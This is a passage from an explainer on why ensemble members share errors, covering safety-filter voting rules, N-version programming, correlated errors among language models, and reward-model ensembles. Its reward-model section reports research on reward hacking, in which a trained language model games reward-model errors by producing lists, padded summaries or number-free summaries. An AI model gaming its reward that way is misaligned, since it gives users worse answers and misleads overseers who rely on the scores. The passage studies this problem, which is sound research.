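If the members always made the same mistakes, all three rules would give 10 percent in both columns. Members of real ensembles share some of their mistakes, so a majority vote usually helps less than it does in the table.

Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, compared several rules on DeepAccident, a set of simulated drives with 57,000 labelled frames from six cameras. An action counted as unsafe if it came in the five frames before a collision. The members combined two pretrained image networks with three training methods, with five members for each of the six combinations. The rules were:

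- Averaging adds up the members' safety scores with equal weights, while weighted averaging learns the weights from data.
- Majority voting counts each member once and treats a tie as unsafe.
- "Consensus" asks two members first. If they disagree, the majority vote of all 30 decides. Despite its name, this rule does not require unanimity.

| Rule | Members | Safe actions allowed | Unsafe actions stopped |
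|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | All 30 | 90.5% | 53.5% |
| Weighted averaging | 10, one image network | 79.1% | 72.0% |
| Majority vote | All 30 | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Consensus, two similar members first | 2, then all 30 | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Consensus, two specialists first | 2, then all 30 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote | 10, the most cautious training method | 19.0% | 99.5% |

With the same 30 members, averaging the scores stopped just over half of the unsafe actions, while a majority vote stopped four fifths. One extreme score can dominate an average. If three members score an action 5, −1 and −1, where positive means safe, the average is 1 and the action goes ahead, although two of the three scored it unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai likewise credit the vote with suppressing members that disagree with the rest on a given input.

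The consensus rule uses disagreement to save computation. When the first two members were similar, it used the full ensemble for only 22 percent of decisions, but the share of unsafe actions it stopped was about 5 percentage points lower than with the full vote. It missed these actions because the first two members agreed they were safe, so the full ensemble was not consulted. When the first two members were specialists, one good at recognising safe actions and the other unsafe ones, it used the full ensemble for 59 percent of decisions.

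The ensemble in the last row also uses a majority vote, but it stopped four out of five safe actions because nearly all of its members were cautious, and a voting rule can't correct a bias that most members share.

Even the best-balanced ensemble would be hard to use in a car. If 100 of every 10,000 actions were unsafe, the majority vote of all 30 members would stop 81 of them, along with about 2,280 safe actions. About 97 percent of its interventions would therefore be unnecessary. Tabbara and Sibai used the ensembles only to classify recorded actions, not to control a car, so their experiment doesn't show whether the unnecessary interventions would be harmless delays or would cause new violations, as happened with member 2 on the simulated highway.

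## When all members are wrong together

Low disagreement shows that training led the members to similar answers, which may all be wrong. The five surrogates for the braking car learned from the same simulated runs. If none of those runs took place on ice, all five may predict a dry-road margin there. If the simulator overstates the grip of worn tyres, every member learns the same error. The members also share an architecture, which limits how they extrapolate, and a training objective, which can pull predictions for rare, dangerous starts towards the average. Large networks are often adapted from the same pretrained base, a network already trained on a large general data set. If the base does not represent a detail, every member may miss it.

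### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own, and that these parts are independent. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.6, then the shared part has a variance of 0.6 and each member's own part has a variance of 0.4.

When the tester compares the members, the shared part cancels out. The visible spread therefore has a variance of only 0.4 on average, if the tester divides by *M* − 1. Averaging the predictions shrinks the members' own parts but leaves the shared part as it was. For *M* members with correlation *ρ*,

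variance of the visible spread = 1 − *ρ*

error variance of the average = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*.

With five members, the error variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68. Ten members lower it to 0.64, and adding more never brings it below 0.6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same result as an effective number of members, *M*/(1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*). Here, five members are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

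| Correlation | Variance of the visible spread | Error variance, average of five | Error variance, very many members | Typical error ÷ visible spread, five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

As the correlation rises, the members agree more closely while their average becomes less accurate. If the errors are normally distributed and the spread has its average size, a band of two standard deviations around the average contains the true value 87 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.6, but only 49 percent of the time at 0.9. In the crash-simulation test, the ensemble's bands contained the true value 42 percent of the time, close to the figure in the last row.

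If the correlation between members' errors is 0.6 on dry roads and 0.9 on ice, calibrating on dry roads multiplies every spread by 1.3, but the spread on ice should be multiplied by 3.

### Why the outputs alone cannot reveal a shared error

On the dry road, the surrogates predicted margins of 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.3 and 4.6 metres. These predictions are accurate if the true margin is 4.3 metres, but if it is −1 metre, every member overestimates it by more than 5 metres. No measure of disagreement can distinguish the two cases, because every such measure uses only the predictions, which are the same in both. Afrin and Shihab prove this for ensembles in general. If the true value falls by any amount and the members' shared error rises by the same amount, the predictions do not change.

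The tester therefore needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as simulations from randomly chosen starting states where the members agree that the car is safe. A search guided by disagreement never runs this check, because it simulates starting states where the members disagree.

The outside evidence can also be misleading. Suppose the tester measures real stopping distances with an instrument whose own errors have a variance of 0.5. The same measurement error enters the comparison with every member, so it looks exactly like a shared error, and the estimated error variance of the average rises from 0.68 to 1.18. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references with independent errors. For each run, the tester multiplies the ensemble's error against one reference by its error against the other, then averages these products over all runs. The independent measurement errors cancel out on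 average, which leaves 0.68. This method fails if the two instruments share a fault.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced the same problem long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

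Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

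Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the observed rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. If failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures for this pair would be 0.3.

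Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four other students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The students also gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest.

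Disagreement would still have exposed these failures if all 27 programs had run together, since no more than eight ever failed on the same input. Real systems run two or three versions, and a pair like programs 8 and 20 offers little protection unless their wrong answers differ.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that the method is useless. They also warned that their result concerns one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

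Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't show whether versions of a program fail together rarely enough for the most reliable systems. Showing with 95 percent confidence that two versions fail together less than once in 100 million runs would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure. N-version programming has recently attracted new interest because language models write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

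### Deep ensembles and one larger network

The 27 students chose their own algorithms, but the members of a deep ensemble usually differ only in their starting parameters and the order of their training data, so there is less reason to expect their errors to be independent. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement among such members provides any information that a single network does not. They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar photographs.

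Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar photographs, as earlier studies had found. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and unfamiliar photographs on which the members were, on average, equally unsure of their answers. The difference in disagreement shrank to a few percent or was no longer statistically significant. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs because each one was less confident about them. So if all members are confident about an unfamiliar photograph, disagreement is no more likely to give a warning than on a familiar one.

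They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of equal accuracy. Both improved on a single small network's predictions for largely the same photographs. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on a newer test set. A single network's accuracy on familiar photographs predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones quite well, and ensembles that combined different architectures did no better on unfamiliar photographs than this relationship predicts.

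These results concern image classifiers, whose output probabilities already express some uncertainty. A surrogate that predicts only a margin has no such probabilities, so disagreement may add more information. The unfamiliar photographs showed the same kinds of objects as the training data, so the tests provide little evidence about larger changes. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a simple way to improve accuracy, but call it dangerous to assume that they solve the problems of single networks when conditions change.

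### Mistakes that separately built models share

Language models from different companies also make correlated errors, even though they should differ more than five copies of one network. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

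*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme answers. At a correlation of 0.65, by the formula above, 15 models with equal error variances are worth only 1.5 independent ones. Pairs from the same family were not clearly more correlated than other pairs. Mistakes in the answer key would also make the models' errors correlate, but removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 percent.

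Models can also pick the same wrong answer. When several models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The paper attributes the vote's low accuracy to shared errors. The vote also gave the weaker models the same weight as the best one, which may explain part of the gap.

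*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

### Reward models and human judgment

For a language model's answers, the specification is often human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model's probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))), and training makes the observed choices as likely as possible.

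The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model to get high scores for bad answers. Ensembles looked like a natural defence, because a bad answer that one reward model scores highly might get low scores from the others.

Early results were mixed. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Gleave and Irving tested disagreement in 2022 for choosing which answers people should compare next. It worked no better than random choice, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to the real error. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but they used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

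Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and directly examined the effect of the pretrained base. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then adapted each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. These models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models with different bases each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

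Scores from different reward models are not automatically comparable. The preference formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a model can add any constant to all its scores for a question without changing its predictions. Two models that rank the answers identically could then seem to disagree widely. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

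They built ensembles of five reward models, and each ensemble picked the best of many summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members shared one base, and 90 percent with an ensemble whose members had separate bases. Penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation of the scores made little difference compared with a plain average.

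Separate bases did not stop reward hacking when the language model trained on the ensemble's scores:

- In a task that called for helpful answers, about half of the answers became lists, compared with 8 percent of the answers in the human-labelled data.
- Summaries of forum posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries that the reward models scored for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault but less useful.

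All the members scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the language model towards unusual answers, where every member extrapolates from its learned preferences in the same wrong way. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data and partly missed the problem. A different language model that had not seen those data detected more reward hacking.

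### What later work on reward models adds

The formula for the average's error helps explain why training produces such habits. Suppose an ensemble picks the best-scoring of *K* answers, and its average score has an error variance of *v*. If the errors are roughly normal and average out to zero for each question, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most √(2*v* ln *K*). For 1,000 answers and five members, this bound is 1.7 standard deviations of a single member's error if the members' errors are independent, and 3.1 if their correlation is 0.6. Adding members lowers the bound towards zero if the errors are independent, but only to about 2.9 if their correlation is 0.6.

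Afrin and Shihab also let ensembles of up to five reward models choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where an exact check shows which answers are correct. Ensembles of five chose correct answers more often than single models did, by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8), and overestimated the chosen answers less. No other way of combining the scores, including a penalty for disagreement, clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3 percent of the problems, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

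*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensemble methods in which the members share most of their parameters and differ only in their final layers or in small added components. These methods save most of the resources that five full models would need, but they keep the shared base that Eisenstein and colleagues found to be a weakness. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) applies an ensemble to language models that learn from their own answers without human labels. It averages the answer frequencies of several models, which reduces the reward for one model's confident mistake but would still give a high reward to a mistake that all of them make.

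### Making the members differ

Engineers can give each member different data. If the number of simulated runs is fixed, each member learns from fewer of them and becomes less accurate. Bagging made deep ensembles worse in the tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Splitting the runs can't remove a fault in the simulator that produced all of them. Removing it would take real test drives or a second simulator with different physics, both of which cost much more.

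Separate pretraining lets every member train on all the task data, but it multiplies the most compute-intensive part of training by the number of members. Results for reward models show that it reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them, because all the members still learn from the same human choices.

A third approach adds a term to the training loss that rewards disagreement. For any true margin *y*, the following identity holds exactly:

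(*μ̄* − *y*)² = average of (*μ*ₘ − *y*)² − variance of the members' predictions.

Increasing the variance among members improves their average prediction only if their average squared error rises by less than the variance does. Suppose the true margin is 3 metres and two members both predict 4. If training pushes their predictions to 3 and 5, the variance rises from 0 to 1, but their average squared error rises from 1 to 2. The average prediction is still 4 metres, which is wrong by 1 metre. The new spread would alert the tester to this case, but the same training may also push members apart where they were right, causing false alarms.

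A less demanding way to make classifiers differ is to vary only the probabilities they assign to the wrong classes. Members can then agree on the right answer but tend to make different mistakes when misled. Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, cite earlier work in which this made ensembles more robust to deliberately altered images. The method does not protect against an unfamiliar input that resembles one wrong class so closely that every member chooses that class.

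### Selecting members that rarely err together

Instead of changing the training, Amir and colleagues train more networks than they need and use a verifier to choose among them. This is the method of *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*. Their later work on controllers keeps networks that agree, on the hypothesis that good controllers resemble each other, whereas this method replaces networks that tend to fail on the same inputs. It works as follows:

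1. Train ten networks and find 200 images that all ten label correctly.
2. Pick any five networks as the first ensemble.
3. For each pair in the ensemble and each image, ask the verifier whether some small change to the image makes both networks wrong. The share of images where this is possible is the pair's mutual error score.
4. Give each member a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus its average mutual error score with the other members.
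5. Replace a member that has a low score with an unused network that scores higher in its place. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no replacement helps or time runs out.

Each replacement lowers the number of mutual errors on the 200 images, so the procedure can't go round in circles.

Amir and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with tiny networks of 30 ReLUs each. In the first ensemble, the two members with the lowest uniqueness scores had 88.4 and 88.6 percent for one size of change, so each had mutual errors with an average partner near about 23 of the 200 images. Replacing either member with a network from outside the ensemble made the ensemble's labels more robust on 200 other test images and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Deliberately bad replacements made another ensemble less robust. Experiments with pictures of clothing gave similar results, apart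 from one reversal that they attribute to timeouts.

Verification takes a lot of computation even for such small networks. Checking the pairs in one ensemble of five took 12,000 queries, one for each combination of ten pairs, 200 images and six perturbation sizes. Most of these queries took a few seconds, and about 1 percent timed out. When all five networks were checked at once, 35 percent of the queries were still unfinished after 24 hours. A faster gradient-based search found mutual errors in only 27,703 cases, compared with 49,978 for the verifier, so it makes members look more independent than they are.

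Scores for pairs don't determine how often all members fail together, according to a result by Chen (2026) that Afrin and Shihab cite. Suppose three members each fail on 10 percent of inputs, and each pair fails together on 2 percent. All three might fail on the same 2 percent, where they could agree on a wrong answer. Or each pair might fail together on a different 2 percent, so that at least one member is right on every input.

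The scores also measure something slightly different from hidden errors. They count a mutual error even if one network reads a 9 as a 2 and the other reads it as a 7, which the tester would notice as disagreement. A network may also earn a high uniqueness score simply because it rarely errs. Finally, the method starts only from images that all networks label correctly, so it leaves out digits to which all ten networks gave the same wrong label. These made up about 0.3 percent of the digits on which all ten agreed.

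### An ensemble with one failed member

Kovács and colleagues studied a more limited problem, in which only one member fails. Their ensembles use soft voting, which averages the members' probabilities and picks the class with the highest average. For each of five architectures, they built 100 ensembles of five classifiers that recognize digits. In each ensemble, they replaced one member with a network trained without three of the ten digits.

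Accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. The average gap between the two most likely classes shrank by 9 to 12 percent, and the predicted class changed for at most 1.2 percent of the images. On ordinary digits, four sound members can therefore usually outvote a faulty one.

Kovács and colleagues also used Marabou, the verifier from the work on controllers, to check whether any input makes the ensemble's answer change when a member fails. Marabou found such an input for most of the ensembles it could handle, although these inputs were artificial patterns, not real digits. It proved only some ensembles free of such inputs. For the two convolutional architectures, a type of network common in image recognition, the computer ran out of memory every time. The paper's abstract, which mentions "provable guarantees of fault tolerance", sounds more positive than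 these results.

Kovács and colleagues also verified a different voting rule from the one used in the accuracy tests. Those tests used soft voting, which averages the members' probabilities, but Marabou can't handle the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, so the verified rule adds up the raw scores instead. Suppose four members each score class A 2 points above class B, and a faulty fifth member scores B 10 points above A. B wins by 2 points when the raw scores are added, but soft voting gives A an average probability of 70 percent. A counterexample or proof for one rule may therefore not hold for the other.

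Neither test covers a fault that all the members share. If all five networks had trained without examples of the digit 7, they might confidently read each 7 as a 9. Replacing any one of them with another such network would not change the ensemble's answers, so the ensemble would count as robust under this kind of test even though it misread every 7.
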